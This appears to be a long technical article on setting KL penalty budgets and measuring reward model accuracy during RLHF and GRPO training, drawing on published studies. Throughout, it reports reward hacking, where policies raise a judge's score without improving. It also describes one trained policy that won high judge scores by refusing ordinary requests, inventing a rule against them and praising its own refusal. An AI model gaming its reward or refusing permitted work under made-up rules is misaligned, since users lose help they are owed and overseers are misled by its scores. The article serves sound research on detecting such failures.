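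For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$, so doubling every score has no effect. But it doesn't divide the penalty by $\sigma$, which is equivalent to using the original scores with a penalty coefficient of $\beta\sigma$. The penalty can therefore weaken during a run even if $\beta$ is fixed. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and a group's scores have a standard deviation of 2, the effective coefficient is 0.2. If the policy later produces responses that all score nearly the same, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the effective coefficient falls to 0.01.

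### Steering towards a chosen K

Ziegler and colleagues' answer to this unpredictability was to choose a target for K and let a controller adjust β. After each batch, the controller computes the relative error and clips it to at most 0.2 in either direction:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{K_t-K_{\text{target}}}{K_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

With a target of 6 nats and a measured K of 9, the error is 0.5, which the controller clips to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. Doubling β would take 35 such updates in a row. This slow response limits how much noise in the KL estimate changes β, but it also lets K stay above the target for a long time when the learning rate is high.

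The controller also lowers β when K is below the target, which encourages the policy to move further even if the extra movement does no good. Kwa and colleagues worry that in runs with a fixed K, the policy may use its allowed divergence on rare exploits, and the same concern applies here. A developer who wants a ceiling on K can let the controller raise β above its starting value when K is too high, but never lower it below that value.

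### How much KL published runs use

Ziegler and colleagues' targets for 24 tokens and Cohen and colleagues' caps for 256 tokens ranged from 6 to 20 nats.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger KL figures for answers of at most 256 tokens, with most PPO runs staying below 150. It estimates KL as half the squared log ratio, which Schulman called k2 and which can be far from K when the divergence is large. If the log ratio is that of a whole response, a k2 of 150 means that K is at most $\sqrt{300}$, or about 17 nats. If k2 is instead computed for each token and summed over 256 tokens, K could be as high as 277 nats. Using 150 as the KL budget for another run would therefore be a mistake.

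For longer responses, *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (Zhou, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports a response KL of 0.06 after training a model on maths problems using GRPO, with a KL coefficient of 0.01 and sequences of up to about 3,000 tokens. If this is an average per token, a 1,000-token solution would have a K of 60 nats.

KL figures for best-of-n are easier to interpret because they come from a formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Coste and colleagues went up to $n=12{,}500$, or 8.4 nats, and Gao and colleagues up to $n=60{,}000$, or 10 nats. But a KL limit chosen for best-of-n doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning, which Gao and colleagues found uses far more KL for the same amount of optimisation. Some changes to a policy increase KL without changing either the proxy or the gold reward score.

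### Gold reward against KL

Gao and colleagues provided the standard picture of what happens as K grows. Their policies were GPT-3 models, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, and their reward models ranged from 3 million to 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, always marking the response it scored higher as the better one. They plotted the gold score against $d=\sqrt{K}$, because the square root behaves more like a distance. Two formulas fitted the curves, with the starting policy's score set to zero:

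$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. (The paper calls them α and β, but its β is not the penalty coefficient.) The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to about 6 nats, correctly predicted the results at 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near zero KL, because its slope there is infinite.

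Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d=a/2b$ for best-of-n and at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. If $x$ is the distance travelled divided by the distance at the peak, the share of the maximum gain that remains is $x(2-x)$ for best-of-n and $x(1-\log x)$ for reinforcement learning, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$:

| K relative to K at the peak | Gain kept, best-of-n | Gain kept, RL |
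|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One half | 91% | 95% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

So a KL budget doesn't need to be exact, and stopping too early does less harm than stopping too late by the same factor. These percentages depend on how accurate the fits are, and the fits come from one set of GPT-3 models.

The peak's location differs between reward models, so a developer should look for it again after changing reward models. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same K when trained against the same reward model, although the larger one gained less.

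Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence from the initial policy, a penalty raised the score from the reward model used in training but made no measurable difference to the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was like stopping the run early. Because the penalty widened the gap between the two scores, the researchers set it to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

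They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far the policy moves from its own recent version at each update, which slows the growth of K even when the coefficient is zero. Their unpenalised runs were therefore still somewhat restrained.

### A sweep with language models as judges

In a more recent paper, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stronger penalty prevents reward hacking, where the policy raises its training score without doing the task better. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model that scored responses from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores. They then used the largest judge that scored without reasoning first, a Qwen3-14B model, to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO at penalty coefficients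 of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

Reward hacking was similar at every KL coefficient. In the runs with this kind of judge and no KL penalty, most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from the gold judge fell sharply.

The paper reports that policies reach high training scores when the coefficient is "larger than 0.01". This may be a slip for "smaller", since a stronger penalty should make high scores harder to reach. If so, the stronger penalties limited the training score but still didn't prevent the hacking. The sweep compares coefficients, not values of K, so it can't show whether the five runs would lie on one curve when plotted against KL. Since GRPO's penalty weakens as the scores in a group converge, the larger coefficients may have had less effect late in training than their size suggests.

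High accuracy before training did not prevent reward hacking either. In a related experiment, Liu and colleagues trained judges to compare two responses. A Qwen3-8B judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge on 90.0% of test pairs, but the policy trained against it still showed severe reward hacking. The responses in the test pairs came from a pool of other language models, as in most benchmarks.

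### Combining a penalty with several reward models

The clearest case of a small penalty helping comes from Coste and colleagues, who combined it with an ensemble of five reward models. They trained all five on the same data with different random seeds, so that the models' scores would tend to be similar for familiar responses and might differ for strange ones. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences provided the gold scores. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the training labels to simulate disagreement among people.

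The two cautious methods of combining the five scores were worst-case optimisation, which uses the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. If the scores are 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 5.0, the mean is 2.6, much higher than four of the five scores. The lowest score is 1.9, and the mean minus half the variance is 1.88, so one faulty model doesn't give the response a high score under either method.

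| Training signal | Coefficient | Result with 25% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 0.2 | No overoptimisation, but a significant loss of performance |
| Cautious ensemble | 0 | Less overoptimisation, but still some |
| Cautious ensemble | 0.01 | No overoptimisation and no notable loss |

Eliminating overoptimisation took a KL coefficient of 0.2 with a single reward model, but only 0.01 with an ensemble. The ensemble corrects some of the errors that the penalty would otherwise have to keep the policy from exploiting, so a weaker penalty is enough. With a coefficient of 0.01, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best when training was extended from 3,000 to 10,000 steps.

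The ensemble can't help when all five models make the same mistake, which is likely if the mistake comes from their shared data or base model. The models were also small by current standards, with 44 million parameters in the main experiments.

The same experiments give another reason not to rely on a reward model's score on fixed data. Among reward models that differed only in random seed, best-of-n did not overoptimise the one with the highest validation loss, but it did overoptimise others with lower losses.

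### Whether the penalty does more than early stopping

A penalised run can end well even if the penalty was unnecessary, so the fair comparison is with the best checkpoint of an unpenalised run. Many experiments don't make this comparison. In Laidlaw and colleagues' results, for example, training with the KL penalty beat training without it by 7.65 points of true reward, but beat the starting policy by only 0.44. Because the starting policy is also the first checkpoint of an unpenalised run, the penalty could have gained at most 0.44 points over that run's best checkpoint.

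Coste and colleagues compared policies at the end of training, which favors methods that avoid late deterioration. They showed that a cautious ensemble with a small penalty removes the need to know when to stop training. This is useful in practice because finding the right stopping point requires a trustworthy judge throughout the run. They didn't show that the penalty improves true quality at a given K.

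A KL penalty might work better than early stopping because it acts most strongly on the prompts where the policy has moved furthest, whereas early stopping halts learning on every prompt at once. A penalty also discourages changes that don't raise the score, such as a gradual loss of fluency. It can keep training stable too. Zhou and colleagues report that their maths runs failed to converge when they removed every KL term, and early stopping can't fix that problem.

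A developer can test this by training with β at zero and at two positive values, using three seeds for each, and saving checkpoints at K = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 nats. A judge not used in training then compares each checkpoint's responses with the reference policy's. If the results at each K are about the same for every β, the penalty is only a way of stopping early. If the penalised runs do better at the same K, the penalty has a benefit beyond early stopping and is worth keeping.

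### Drift that response KL misses

The penalty applies to the tokens of the response, but the model uses the same parameters to process the prompt, so training can also shift the probabilities it assigns to the prompt's tokens. Zhou and colleagues measured this shift, which they call the query KL, by treating each training prompt as if the model had written it. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,500 maths problems with the usual response penalty, the query KL rose steadily to 0.97 while the response KL stayed nearly flat at 0.06.

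This is different from the prompt shift between a benchmark and a training run. The prompts never changed, so it doesn't directly change a reward model's accuracy. It does show that the policy can change considerably in ways that barely affect the response KL on training prompts. Those changes might affect its answers to other prompts.

When Zhou and colleagues replaced the penalty on the response KL with one on the query KL, the query KL fell to 0.004 and the response KL rose to 0.10. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 68.8% to 80.9%, averaged over sampling temperatures up to 1. Part of the gap may reflect an undertrained baseline, since doubling the number of samples per problem raised ordinary GRPO to 75.2%. In longer runs, ordinary GRPO deteriorated after about 400 steps, first at high temperatures and then at all temperatures, even though the response penalty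 was applied throughout.

These experiments used a program that checks answers, so they don't show what query drift does when a learned reward model supplies the score. A simple precaution is to measure K on a few hundred prompts outside the training set. If K is much higher on those prompts than on the training prompts, the policy has moved further in general use than the training log shows.

### Why reasoning training dropped the penalty

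Models that learn to solve maths and coding problems usually get their reward from a verifier, such as a program that compares the final answer with the known one. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source training system for reasoning models, removed the KL term. The paper argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. Removing the term also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model.

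If a new style of reasoning adds 0.05 nats of KL per token, a 5,000-token solution has a K of 250 nats. At β = 0.01 the penalty is 2.5 points, more than the whole reward if a correct answer earns 1 point. The usual defence of the penalty is also weaker when a program grades solutions by comparing final answers, since the program doesn't become less accurate just because the reasoning looks unfamiliar.

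Verifiers do make mistakes, but adjusting β can't separate those mistakes from correct answers. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, point out that under the exact solution the share of wrong answers among those a verifier accepts is the same at every β. Every accepted answer earns the same reward, so training multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. Suppose the reference policy answers correctly 10% of the time and gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 2% of the time:

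| β | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 2% | 88% |
| 1 | 23% | 5% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 8% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 17% | less than 0.1% |

In every row, one in six accepted answers is wrong. The strong penalty in the top row reduces accepted errors only by reducing correct answers too.

Real training departs from this solution. Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. In the starting model, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted answers. When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training cut this share to 2.5%, because the verifier penalised that answer on the other 63 problems. When every problem had the same accepted wrong answer, the share rose to 16.0% on average but varied widely between seeds. Tripling the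 learning rate in this second case raised the share by 60 percentage points instead of 3, but the verifier's rewards were almost the same, so a developer logging only β and the reward would have missed the difference.

Practice now differs by the source of the reward. Training with a verifier often uses little or no KL penalty, although Zhou and colleagues kept a coefficient of 0.01 in their baseline. With learned reward models, Malik and colleagues still used a coefficient of 0.05 for most of their PPO runs. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out by default even though a language model supplied the reward, because they saw no benefit from it. The argument for dropping the penalty in reasoning training doesn't apply when a language model supplies the reward, since a learned judge can become less accurate as the responses change.

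### Setting and logging a budget

A budget should come from a pilot run with the same reward model, prompts and training algorithm. The developer trains with a small β, saves checkpoints as K doubles, and has an independent judge compare each checkpoint's responses with the reference policy's. Suppose 400 comparisons at each checkpoint give these win rates:

| K (nats) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
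| Win rate | 55% | 62% | 64% | 61% | 52% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the results at 4, 8 and 16 nats are indistinguishable. The sensible budget is 4 nats, because going too far does more harm than stopping short, and a smaller divergence leaves less room for errors the judge missed.

The judge can be wrong as well. Liu and colleagues trained one policy that earned high scores from a gpt-oss-120b judge by refusing ordinary requests, inventing a rule that forbade them, and then praising its own refusal. Someone should read a sample of responses from each checkpoint before choosing one.

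When a reward model's scores are roughly normal with standard deviation $s$, a starting value for the penalty coefficient is $\beta=s/\sqrt{2K}$, where $K$ is the KL budget in nats. With $s=1$ and $K=4$, this gives 0.35, far above the coefficients in common use. If this penalty makes learning too slow, the developer can use a smaller one. In either case, the developer should stop the run when the KL divergence reaches 4 nats.

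The log should include K as a total per response, computed from unclipped log ratios, along with the estimator, the sampling temperature and the average response length. It should also include the highest values of K among individual prompts and the value on prompts outside the training set. To make changes in K explainable, it should record β, the learning rate, the number of steps and the spread of scores within each prompt. A new reward model, a different score scale or much longer responses would require another pilot, even if β stays the same.

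## Measuring the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses

A developer can measure on-policy accuracy by sampling pairs of responses from the policy during training and having a trusted judge label them. This requires no theory about which of the reward model's errors the policy can reach. The main cost is the labels, because a five-percentage-point fall in accuracy is hard to detect with a few hundred pairs.

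### Collecting the pairs

The developer repeats the procedure used for the reference policy's pairs at each saved checkpoint. The prompts stay the same throughout, so that a change of prompts can't be mistaken for drift. They are of the kind the run uses but are kept out of training. The labeller should not see the scores or know which checkpoint produced the answers.

Ackermann and colleagues define the accuracy at each checkpoint with a gold reward model as the labeller:

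$$\text{Acc}_\pi=P_{\,y_1,y_2\sim\pi}\Big[\,r\text{ and }r_{\text{gold}}\text{ rank }y_1\text{ and }y_2\text{ in the same order}\Big]$$

Plotting this against $K$ shows how accuracy changes as the policy drifts.

A change in sampling temperature alone can slightly shift the distribution of responses. In Ackermann and colleagues' language model experiments, the reward model was trained on responses sampled at a temperature of 1, but PPO sampled at 0.7, so the policy's responses differed slightly from the reward model's training data even before the first update.

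A language model that labels response pairs should see each pair in both orders. Ackermann and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.1 nano slightly preferred whichever summary came first. For their evaluation, they asked it to compare each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as ties.

### A toy example of falling accuracy

Ackermann and colleagues showed the reward model's accuracy falling in a toy problem without text. Each "response" is a point in a square, and the true reward is a bumpy function of its position. The starting policy picks points from a normal distribution around the centre. The reward model is a neural network with one hidden layer of four units. It is too small to fit every bump, so it fits best where the starting policy's points are common.

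This reward model was accurate on the starting policy's points, but its accuracy fell quickly as PPO moved the policy away from them. The true reward rose at first and then declined. More data from the starting policy would not have solved the problem, because when a model can't fit the whole function, its best fit depends on where the data lies.

Reward models for text are far larger than those in the toy problem, so the toy problem doesn't show how quickly their accuracy falls. In their language model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues reported gold scores, win rates and KL divergence, but not the reward model's accuracy on pairs of the policy's own responses.

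### Reference pairs, policy pairs and mixed pairs

The two responses in a pair can both come from the reference policy, both from the current policy, or one from each. Reference pairs give the starting accuracy. Policy pairs show whether the reward model still ranks the policy's better responses above its worse ones, which GRPO relies on. Mixed pairs show whether the reward model correctly measures how much the policy has improved.

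Overrating that applies equally to all the policy's responses shows up only in mixed pairs. Suppose the current policy opens every response in a confident style, and the reward model adds 4 points for that style but otherwise scores perfectly. Four responses from each policy to the same prompt might look like this:

| Source | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
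| Current policy | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 5, 7, 9, 11 |

The reward model ranks every reference pair and every policy pair correctly. However, it prefers the current policy's response in 13 of the 16 mixed pairs, but that response is better in only 6. Its accuracy on mixed pairs is 56%. Average quality has fallen from 5 to 4, while the average score has risen from 5 to 8.

With mixed pairs, it helps to compare the predicted win rate with the actual one, because accuracy alone doesn't show which policy the reward model overrates. Suppose the developer adds these measurements to the pilot run that set the KL budget:

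| K (nats) | Accuracy, policy pairs | Accuracy, mixed pairs | Predicted win rate | Actual win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 74% | 70% | 80% | 62% |
| 16 | 72% | 62% | 95% | 61% |
| 32 | 70% | 52% | 99% | 52% |

Accuracy on policy pairs falls by only 5 points over the whole run. By 32 nats, the reward model scores almost every policy response above the reference policy's, so its accuracy on mixed pairs nearly equals the policy's actual win rate.

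### Early measurements with human labels

Stiennon and colleagues used similar mixed pairs when they found overoptimisation in 2020, with human-written summaries in place of the reference policy's responses. They also tested pairs in which both summaries came from trained policies, and their reward models agreed with labellers on 62% of these. ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from the supervised models but only about 50% of pairs from the trained policy. The policies were trained against the reward model, so they had not learned to exploit ROUGE. An automatic measure can therefore become less accurate on a policy's responses even if the policy never optimises it, perhaps because the responses now differ in ways the measure doesn't capture.

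### Logging 25,600 responses with known answers

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, avoided the cost of human labels by using maths problems with known answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 100 steps of 256 responses each, or 25,600 responses per run. The reward was a 27-billion-parameter judge's estimate of the probability that the final answer was correct. A program also checked every answer, but the runs with this judge didn't use those checks for training.

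The average reward minus the true share of correct answers stayed between $-0.04$ and $-0.06$ throughout the run. If the policy had learned to exploit the judge, the average reward should have risen relative to the share of correct answers. A constant error like this does little harm in GRPO, because subtracting the group's average reward cancels it.

Agnihotri and Kapoor also measured expected calibration error. They sorted responses into ten bins by predicted probability, compared the average prediction in each bin with the share of answers that were correct, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to bins with more responses. The judge's error was 0.074. A second judge, whose probabilities came from the same base model's next-token predictions, had an error of 0.141 and underrated the policy by 0.09 to 0.13.

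A judge's measured ranking accuracy depends on which responses are compared. Across all prompts, the first judge scored a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 95.6% of the time. This figure partly reflects its ability to tell easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help with ranking answers to the same problem, as GRPO requires. In groups of eight answers with exactly one correct, the judge gave the correct answer the top score 59.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

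The policy did change during the run. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, and its average response there grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens. But Agnihotri and Kapoor don't report the $K$ it reached, so their results can't be plotted against $K$. They used only one random seed. Their judge, built by their own company, FuturixAI, was much larger than the policy, and a small policy may be less able to find a large judge's mistakes. The result may also not carry over to open-ended tasks, because flattery and style have less room to affect the reward when the judge checks a final number than when it judges an essay.

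In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the same starting model on 1,758 problems that it mostly failed. The judge's average estimate was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct, so the judge now overrated the policy by 0.11. They had calibrated the judge on answers of mixed difficulty, and that calibration didn't hold on the harder problems. This run's reward also gave partial credit for correct steps, so the prompts weren't the only difference between the runs. Still, the change of prompts shifted the judge's average error by more than 0.15, while 100 steps of training on the original problems shifted it by no more than 0.02.

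### How many labels the test needs

Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the accuracies at two checkpoints. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each checkpoint needs about

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{a_1(1-a_1)+a_2(1-a_2)}{(a_1-a_2)^2}$$

independent pairs. For a fall from 75% to 70%, this is $7.85\times0.3975/0.0025$, or about 1,250.

Incorrect labels increase this number. By the earlier formula for agreement with an imperfect labeller, the measured fall is only $2c-1$ times the true one, where $c$ is the labeller's accuracy. With labels that are 75% accurate, a true fall from 75% to 70% looks like a fall from 62.5% to 60%. The table gives the number of pairs needed at each checkpoint:

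| True fall in accuracy | Perfect labels | 90% accurate labels | 75% accurate labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% to 65% | 330 | 550 | 1,500 |
| 75% to 70% | 1,250 | 2,130 | 5,960 |
| 75% to 73% | 7,550 | 13,100 | 37,000 |

The developer can estimate $c$ by having two people label the same pairs. If they are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, they agree with probability $g=c^2+(1-c)^2$, so

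$$c=\frac{1+\sqrt{2g-1}}{2},\qquad \text{true accuracy}=\frac{\text{measured accuracy}-(1-c)}{2c-1}$$

The correction can be large. In Stiennon and colleagues' results on news summaries, labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time, which gives $c=0.79$. Their larger reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time. The correction raises this to 78%, which is about as accurate as one labeller.

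The correction is less reliable when people disagree because they have different preferences, since neither has made a mistake. It also fails when the labeller and the reward model share a bias. If both prefer long answers, they will agree on many pairs that both get wrong, and measured accuracy will be too high.

Label quality can also change during training. Suppose the reward model's accuracy stays at 75%, but the policy's responses become harder to judge and the labeller's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. Measured accuracy then falls from 70% to 67.5%, even though the reward model is no worse. Having two people label some of the pairs at every checkpoint would reveal the drop in label quality.

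More pairs are needed when several come from the same prompt, because they provide less information than the same number of pairs from different prompts. If results for pairs that share a prompt have a correlation of 0.2, taking four pairs per prompt raises the requirement from 1,250 pairs to 2,000. Comparing five later checkpoints with the first also gives five chances of a false alarm. Testing each at the 1% level keeps the overall risk below 5%, but raises the requirement from 1,250 pairs to about 1,860.

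If that many labels are too expensive, the developer can train a second reward model on preference data that wasn't used to train the first, then score the policy's responses with both. A growing difference between their scores is a warning. Continued agreement is weaker evidence, because both models can make the same mistakes, as the members of an ensemble can.

### When responses become more alike

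Training tends to concentrate a policy's responses on a few that score well. Two samples from the trained policy may then be closer in quality, and so harder to rank, than two samples from the reference policy.

Suppose the true quality of responses to a prompt is normally distributed with standard deviation $q$, and the reward model's errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $e$. Its accuracy on two random responses is

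$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{q}{e}$$

When $q=e$, accuracy is 75%. If training halves the spread in quality and the errors stay the same size, accuracy falls to 65%. If the errors also halve, because similar responses tend to receive similar errors, accuracy stays at 75%.

To separate harder pairs from a worse reward model, the labeller can record whether each pair is clear or close. Suppose the reward model gets 90% of clear pairs and 60% of close pairs right throughout the run:

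| Checkpoint | Clear pairs | Close pairs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Trained policy | 20% | 80% | 66% |

With the trained policy's clear and close pairs weighted equally, as in the reference sample, the reward model's accuracy returns to 75%. The 9-point fall therefore comes entirely from the larger share of close pairs. A fall in the weighted accuracy would have meant that the reward model had become worse at judging pairs of similar difficulty. The labeller should decide which pairs are close, because the reward model's errors would affect a classification based on the gap between its scores.

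For problems with checkable answers, the developer can limit the test to pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. Agnihotri and Kapoor also compared their judges separately on groups of eight answers with one correct, groups with two correct, and so on. The unadjusted accuracy is still worth reporting because training uses the close pairs too.

### Similar accuracy, different policies

Equally accurate reward models can train different policies for reasons other than the scale of their scores. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out a judgement before choosing between two responses. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, Qwen3-14B chose the better response 74.1% of the time and RRM-32B 74.7%. When each was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy, the rewards rose steadily during training. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but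 the one trained with RRM-32B became much worse.

A judge might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply but cite its bullet points as the reason, and a policy trained on such judgements can learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair of replies and check whether the judge's explanation matched it. The explanations didn't match for 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's.

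They then counted a judgement as correct only if both the choice and the explanation were right. Across the judges they tested, this stricter score had a correlation of 0.947 with the average performance of the trained policies, compared with 0.366 for ordinary accuracy. Results for six of the judges show where the difference comes from:

| Judge | Right choice | Right choice and explanation | Policy's average score |
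|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on choices | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on explanations too | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on choices | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on explanations too | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

Among these six, ordinary accuracy has a correlation of 0.81 with the policy's score, and the stricter measure has 0.90. The much larger difference in the paper therefore depends on RRM-32B. That case matters because developers most want to predict when a policy will collapse, and only the stricter measure gave any sign of this collapse, though a single case is weak evidence for a general rule.

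These accuracies come from fixed benchmarks, so the experiment doesn't test whether on-policy accuracy predicts policy quality better than benchmark accuracy does. A developer who uses a generative reward model could apply the explanation check to pairs that include the policy's own responses. In Lai and colleagues' runs, the judge compared each of the policy's responses with a stored response from another model and gave a reward of $+1$ or $-1$, so in a run like theirs the check would use those pairs.

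### How widely the scores are spread

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so the more accurate of two reward models can train the worse policy. Suppose a reference policy gives a good and a bad answer to every prompt equally often. The first reward model always scores the good answer higher, but only by 0.01 points. The second scores it 1 point higher on 80% of prompts and 1 point lower on the rest. With $\beta=0.05$, the best policy under the first reward model gives good answers only 55% of the time, because $e^{0.01/0.05}$ is only 1.22. The best policy under the second gives good answers 80% of the time.

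Multiplying every score from the first reward model by 100 would fix this example, but it wouldn't help if the scores were well spread on some prompts and nearly identical on others. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which evens out the spread across prompts but also magnifies small, meaningless differences between nearly identical responses.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained T5 models, an older family of language models, to answer factual questions, using separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. In the T5-small runs they analysed in detail, the reward models that produced the best policies gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality.

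This is mixed evidence that variable rewards help. The reward models that evaluated the finished policies were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the best ones used in training, so some of the apparent advantage of moderate accuracy could come from errors in the evaluation.

A short calculation shows how accuracy and spread work together. Suppose a small update multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\lambda r}$ and rescales the probabilities to add up to one, which is the form of the exact solution with $\lambda=1/\beta$. At the start of the update, average true quality $u$ changes at the rate

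$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[u]}{d\lambda}=\mathrm{Cov}(u,r)=\mathrm{corr}(u,r)\times\mathrm{sd}(u)\times\mathrm{sd}(r)$$

for each prompt. The correlation measures how well scores follow true quality, as accuracy does more roughly. The standard deviations measure how much the policy's responses differ in quality and in score. If the correlation is 0.7 and both standard deviations are 1, quality improves at a rate of 0.7. If the scores' standard deviation falls to 0.1, the rate falls to 0.07, although every ranking may be the same as before.

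The rate is zero if all the responses are equally good, however accurate the reward model is. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main experiment, 57% of groups had eight correct answers or eight incorrect ones, so the judge's better ranking could help in fewer than half of the groups. Developers should therefore record the standard deviation of scores within each prompt, alongside accuracy, at each checkpoint. If answers can be checked, they should also record the share of prompts on which the policy's answers are all correct or all incorrect.

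## What to change when benchmark accuracy no longer carries over

The right change depends on which check failed. If the reward model does badly on pairs from the reference policy, the developer needs a different reward model, because adjusting the KL penalty can't close an accuracy gap that exists before training starts. If accuracy was good at first and fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy, options include changing the penalty's reference policy and collecting new labels. If training can amplify a particular error even at small $K$, the developer has to find and correct that error.

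### When accuracy is already low on reference pairs

Malik and colleagues advise developers to reuse a leading reward model's recipe instead of its checkpoint. The developer uses the published preference data and training settings to train a new reward model from the same SFT model that the run will start from. They base this advice on their PPO runs, in which high-scoring reward models barely improved the policy if they were built on a different base model.

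Training a new reward model can take little compute. Ackermann and colleagues trained one with a billion parameters on 278,496 pairs in 42 minutes, using eight A100 GPUs. Labels cost more than the compute, and the developer will need some if the published data doesn't cover the run's prompts. The old checkpoint's benchmark score doesn't establish how accurate the new reward model is, so the developer also needs labelled reference pairs held out from its training.

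### Reweighting old comparisons

When accuracy falls with drift, the obvious remedy is to label new responses. Off-policy corrected reward modelling, which Ackermann and colleagues proposed in 2025, tries to avoid that expense by retraining the reward model on its original pairs. Pairs that the current policy would be likely to write count for more. The method multiplies each pair's loss by

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

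Each old pair's weight is the product of its two responses' probability ratios, where each ratio is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. A pair whose responses have each become three times as likely therefore counts nine times. The weight doesn't depend on which response the labellers chose, because they would judge the same two responses the same way whichever policy wrote them. With these weights, the expected loss on the old pairs equals the expected loss on pairs from the current policy.

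This helps when the reward model can't fit every response well, because the weights shift its errors to responses that the policy no longer produces. In Ackermann and colleagues' toy problem, retraining the reward model this way after every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the best possible one in three rounds.

The raw weights are useless for long responses because a few pairs hold most of the total weight. A standard measure of effective sample size divides the number of pairs by the average squared weight, which is $1+\chi^2_{\text{pair}}$ and is at least $e^{2K}$. When $K$ is 5 nats, 278,496 pairs are therefore equivalent to fewer than 13 equally weighted ones.

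Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, so a raw weight of $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) becomes 1.02. They also replace the ratio's denominator with a mixture of 90% reference policy and 10% current policy, which keeps the ratio below 10 before flattening and below 1.0024 afterwards. A weight falls to 0.90 only if the pair has become $e^{100}$ times less likely.

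The resulting weights are nearly equal, so it is unclear how much they change the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues suggest an exponent that roughly gives the geometric mean of the token ratios. For a 106-token response, that exponent would be about 0.01, ten times the value they used. Exponents between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates from 70.0% to 74.3%, with no steady trend, compared with 64.4% for PPO.

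### Training in stages

Retraining the reward model after every policy update would be ideal but far too slow, so Ackermann and colleagues train the policy on 100,000 samples, retrain the reward model, and repeat. Each time they switch reward models, they reset the optimiser and PPO's value network, which predicts the final score from an unfinished response. The value network needs resetting because it was trained on the old reward model's scores. They also make the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty, because the reweighted reward model should be most accurate for that policy. Shorter stages gave worse results, possibly because the value network is unreliable early in each stage.

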